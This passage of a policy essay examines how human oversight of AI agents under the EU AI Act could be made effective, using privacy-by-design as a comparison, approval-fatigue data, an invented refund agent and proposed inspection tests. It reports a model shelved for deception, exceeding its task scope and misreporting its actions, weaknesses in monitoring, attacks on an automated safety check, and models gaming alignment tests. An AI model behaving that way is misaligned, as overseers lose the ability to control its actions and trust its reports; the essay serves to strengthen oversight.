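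Gardhouse and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that occasional checks on a finished product can control something that keeps acting in new settings. They want policymakers to change their approach and give regulators better tools to monitor agents in use and intervene. Until then, the decision to hold back the hiring agent would fall mainly to its provider, which would be assessing a product it wants to sell.

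## What the privacy record implies for oversight of AI agents

There is no record yet of how companies respond to Article 14 of the AI Act. There is one for privacy by design, but it is a good guide to oversight only if the privacy and oversight mandates are alike in the ways that affected what companies built.

### How oversight resembles privacy

Both duties are open-ended, and the person who decides what they mean usually works for the company that has to comply. An engineer could defend a stop button, a daily report or a team of reviewers as "effective" oversight.

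Oversight also conflicts with the product's purpose. Advertising companies profit from data that a stricter design would not collect, and the main attraction of an agent is that it works without supervision. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. The AI company Anthropic reports that business customers who let its coding agent run without approving each action submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive anyway, but a manager who reads that figure will see every approval as lost productivity.

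Users often can't see when privacy or oversight fails. A customer can't tell that a backup still holds her deleted records. An office manager won't know until she needs to press an agent's stop button that it leaves queued tasks running.

Privacy and human oversight are most alike in that each has an easy, visible substitute. A website can show a consent banner and still track visitors who refuse, and a developer can have an agent ask for approval before every action, whether or not anyone reads the prompts. Both interrupt people with a question they have little reason to study, and shift responsibility to whoever clicks. If an agent sends money to the wrong person, the company can point out that an employee approved the payment.

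### Where the comparison breaks down

Cookie rules depended on the owners of hundreds of thousands of websites, whereas few companies make the models behind the leading agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. If those three companies trained their models to check back before going beyond a task, most agents would improve at once. This concentration helps less with stop buttons, logs and approval screens, because each agent's developer builds those separately in the software around the model.

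Developers also have their own reasons to want control over their agents. A developer may lose a customer if its agent deletes the customer's database, while websites rarely lose users for tracking them too much. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety after a series of incidents. Few companies seem to have slowed down a product for privacy without a regulator's involvement.

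This self-interest gives a company reason to catch only some mistakes. If a shop's agent pays out too many refunds, the shop loses money and will want to know why. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop saves money, and only the customers have a reason to complain. A company left to itself will probably do a bad job of overseeing refusals, even if it oversees overpayments well.

For anyone drafting a rule, the most important difference between privacy and agent oversight is that oversight needs an attentive person as well as a feature. A private default setting protects a user who never looks at it, but an approval prompt protects nobody if the reviewer clicks without reading. Regulators could apply the rule on defaults more concretely than any other part of Article 25, and that rule has only a partial equivalent in agent oversight. Engineers can block an agent from paying out more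 than €200 by default, and that limit works without anyone watching, but no default can make a reviewer think about a request before approving it.

### What developers document about stops, logs and approvals

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent, using what its developer had published by the end of 2025. Developers unevenly documented the features that matter most for oversight.

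| Feature | What the documents showed for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Stopping or pausing | 20 described a way to do it, and four ran autonomously without describing any |
| Record of actions | Ten gave detailed traces with the model's reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning |
| Approval before acting | Three command-line agents asked before sensitive steps such as editing files, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk ones such as payments |
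| Watching live | Five offered a mode for supervising critical actions as they happened |
| Monitoring of use | 12 offered none, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit |
| Outside testing | Three described some, and there was no information for 23 |

On some business platforms, customers can stop an agent only by stopping all of them at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. A manager who suspects that one agent is misbehaving may then hesitate to stop it, because doing so would also stop the agents that work properly.

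An approval step included in a product's design can also be absent when the product is used. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an action. But agents that start automatically, for instance when a database changes, can run in the background without approval. Many business platforms leave safeguards to the customer, who can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the platform's developer can't foresee every use. This resembles the gap between software vendors and controllers that weakened Article 25.

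Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried some demonstrations but didn't test how the agents behaved, so an agent may have an undocumented stop button, or a documented one that doesn't work. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The index is also almost a year old, which is a long time for these products. It is therefore better evidence of what a buyer or regulator could find out than of how controllable the agents were. The result on that question is poor, since 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty.

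### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

In 2022 Ben Green published a critique of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his objection that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also argued that the policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid blame for the harm. This resembles Waldman's symbolic compliance, with a person as the symbol. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for the habit of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, without explaining what the human does.

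A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies found that people working with AI generally did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse. If that holds for agents, human review could become less useful as the agents improve. But a reviewer may be there for reasons besides accuracy, such as giving a customer someone who can explain a decision and answer for it.

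The most specific evidence about agents comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since most commands are harmless and should be approved.

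An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, a model that classifies each action before the agent carries it out. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 per cent. People caught only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

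Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures when it made the automated check the default for most individual and team customers. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Even if real developers were three times as attentive, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

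The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Many of them probably just want a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure safety. But it does suggest that people read a plan more carefully than one of a long series of requests to run commands. Rule-makers who want reviewers to pay attention should therefore ask them to make fewer, larger decisions.

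A rule requiring a person to approve every action could make an agent less safe if companies treated the approvals as a replacement for automated checks. But automated checks are not human oversight, and someone has to find out what they miss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### An invented refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent that grants or refuses 2,000 refunds a day. The shop, the agent and all the thresholds below are invented. Article 14 would not usually cover this agent under Nannini and colleagues' classification, but it is a convenient example because its work is simple and easy to count.

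If a reviewer takes 20 seconds per action, reviewing all 2,000 of the shop's daily actions takes about 11 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 5 per cent, or 100 actions, takes 33 minutes. The shop could spend two minutes on each of those 100, which would take three hours and 20 minutes. At that pace, reviewing all 2,000 would take almost 67 hours.

The shorter review's value depends on how the shop picks the 100 cases. If 20 of the day's 2,000 actions are wrong, the shop's method puts 15 of them among the 100, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they see, they catch 12 of the 20. If the shop picks the 100 at random, reviewers will see about one wrong action a day and usually catch it. A reviewer who is asked to approve all 2,000, and is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts, will also catch about one.

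The 80 per cent target is far above what those testers achieved. The refund reviewers would have some advantages, since 15 of their 100 cases are wrong and they have reason to look closely. Splitting the cases between two people or two sessions would still be sensible.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make a similar argument about approvals in general. They think the important question is which rule decides when to ask a person, and what information that person gets. They also point out that a sequence of actions can be a violation even when each action looks harmless. A €40 refund is unremarkable unless it is the tenth to the same customer in a month. A reviewer who sees only the latest request can't notice this, so the screen has to show the earlier ones. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test how well such rules work.

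The shop, or a regulator, could turn "can be effectively overseen" into requirements like these.

| What people must be able to do | Testable requirement | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before money moves | The payment system holds every refund above €200 and every third refund to one customer in a month until a reviewer approves it | Submit 50 test claims that meet these conditions and see whether any payment goes out |
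| Protect customers from wrong refusals | Reviewers see at least 30 refusals a day before the customer gets an answer | Compare the refusals with the review records |
| Stop the agent | No new action starts more than five seconds after someone presses stop, and the reviewer gets a list of unfinished ones | Press the button unannounced at a busy time |
| Notice mistakes | Reviewers catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors | Plant ten errors a day for a month |
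| Reconstruct a decision | Someone from outside the team can explain any refund from the logs within ten minutes | Pick 20 old refunds at random |

A fast stop matters because the agent acts so often. If it works through its 2,000 actions in eight hours, it takes one about every 14 seconds, and a stop that took five minutes to work would allow about 20 more.

Ten planted errors a day would add only about three minutes to the 33-minute review. The inspector needs a month of results because one day's are too few to estimate the reviewers' detection rate precisely. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 97 per cent. If they catch 160 of the 200 planted over 20 working days, it is probably between 74 and 86 per cent.

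The requirement about refusals exists because a shop would naturally rank actions by how much money it could lose, and a refusal would then never reach the top 5 per cent. The 33-minute review would look efficient and catch mistakes that cost the shop money, but it would not protect the shop's customers.

### Standards that companies set and check themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI's own safety standard did stop a major release. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that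 it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

Both evaluations bear directly on oversight, since nobody can supervise an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions. This case fits the engineers' view. OpenAI's tests produced comparable results for two models, so people inside the company could act on the finding that the newer model did worse than its predecessor. A policy that only required staff to take oversight seriously would have given them less evidence to cite.

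Judging by OpenAI's explanation, though, no by-design mandate forced the decision. The company also had commercial reasons to avoid selling a deceptive agent. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the standard delayed the product line by weeks, which still matters in this industry.

A company can also rewrite a standard that it set for itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed other decisions that had cost Anthropic money for safety. Both may be right. A legal duty would add the most where a company wants to loosen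 its standard once it becomes hard to keep.

Outsiders also struggle to check how well companies oversee their own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

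That review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text, though it did neither. METR got much more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

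Privacy regulation ran into the same problem with Protiviti's redacted findings about Facebook. Oversight of AI agents may avoid it more easily, because the results of a good test contain few trade secrets. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from the time an agent takes to stop or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. But details of a weakness in monitoring could help someone exploit it. A regulator could receive those details in confidence and publish only whether the company had passed and whether it had fixed the problem.

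### What the three views would advise a rule-maker

Waldman's work suggests that inspectors should give no credit for anything a company can produce without changing the agent, such as an oversight policy, a training certificate or a log with thousands of approvals. They should instead press the stop button and plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Someone other than the provider should choose the tester, because an assessor who relies on the company's own answers may repeat them, as Google's first assessor did. The rule should also say that a reviewer's approval doesn't relieve the company of responsibility. Otherwise the company can use the loophole Green describes and hire someone to approve the agent's actions, then blame that person later.

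Bamberger and Mulligan would probably worry more about who has power inside the company. They would make one senior person responsible for each agent, give that person legal protection like that of German data protection officers, and put trained staff in the team that builds or runs the agent. In the refund shop, the senior person could stop the agent without asking the sales manager, and nobody would judge reviewers by how many cases they cleared in an hour. Bamberger and Mulligan would also object to fixed numbers in a statute. Five seconds may suit refunds, but it is far too slow for an agent that trades shares and needlessly strict for one that drafts letters. An active regulator and publicity about failures would achieve some of what a detailed rule achieves badly.

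The engineers would ask for components that developers can reuse. In the German laboratory, developers protected patients' records most often where the app already had a working system of permissions. If every agent platform came with a tested stop function, a queue for actions that need approval and a log that people can read, fewer developers would have to build their own. Rubinstein and Good's proposal to require mature privacy technologies could be adapted to agents through a technical standard that lists mature methods of control and changes as they improve. Limits on what an agent can do should sit outside the model where possible, as with the shop's payment system.

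These recommendations conflict less than the theories behind them. Legislators could keep the broad duty in the law, along with the rules on who is responsible and who has the power to stop an agent. Standards bodies could write the tests and set different thresholds for different uses. Regulators could then run the tests on a published list of products and tell each provider which tests its product failed, as the ICO did in its successful campaign on British websites' cookies.

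Suppliers should come early on that list. A website's choice of consent tool explained far more about its banner than national guidance did, and a business's choice of platform may similarly explain far more about its agents. A regulator who persuaded ten platforms to hold risky actions by default might reach thousands of companies that would never read the guidance.

The tests would also have to be repeated whenever a provider replaces the model underneath an agent. Reviewers who have learned the old model's typical mistakes may overlook the new one's, so a score from last year is a poor measure of how well they review now. Privacy regulators often ruled on a feature years after the company had changed it. With agents, even a six-month delay could leave regulators judging a product that nobody uses any more.

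Outside testing can improve a safeguard as well as measure how well it works. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's automated check and shared some of the attacks that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share it missed across all sets of attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never seen some of these sets, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the attacks Apollo had shared.

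### When the tests replace the value

Passing any of these tests can become the goal in itself. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's two evaluations, because a later model that passes them may report its actions more honestly in general, or mainly in situations that resemble the evaluations.

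Tests of human reviewers have similar weaknesses. The refund shop could plant only obvious errors, such as a €9,000 refund for a pair of socks. Reviewers might learn what planted errors look like, or reject anything doubtful to protect their score, which would make honest customers wait longer for their money. And if the inspector plants only overpayments, a team could score 100 per cent without noticing any wrongly refused refunds, which is the kind of narrowing that critics of the engineers' view feared for privacy.

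It would help if an outsider wrote the planted errors, based them on real complaints and changed them every few months. The inspector could also count how many correct refunds the reviewers reject. Keeping the broad duty in force would let a regulator act against a company that passes every test while its agent plainly harms people.

The shop should also check a random sample of the 1,900 actions a day that nobody reviews. In the example, five of these are wrong, so a sample of 50 a day would turn up only two or three errors in a 20-day month. If the method for picking risky cases got worse and 15 of the 20 daily errors escaped review, the sample would turn up about eight a month. That would be enough to raise suspicion about the method but not to confirm that it had got worse, so the shop would also have to look at complaints and at refusals that it later reversed. If those rose while reviewers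 still caught 80 per cent of the planted errors, the inspector would need a different test.
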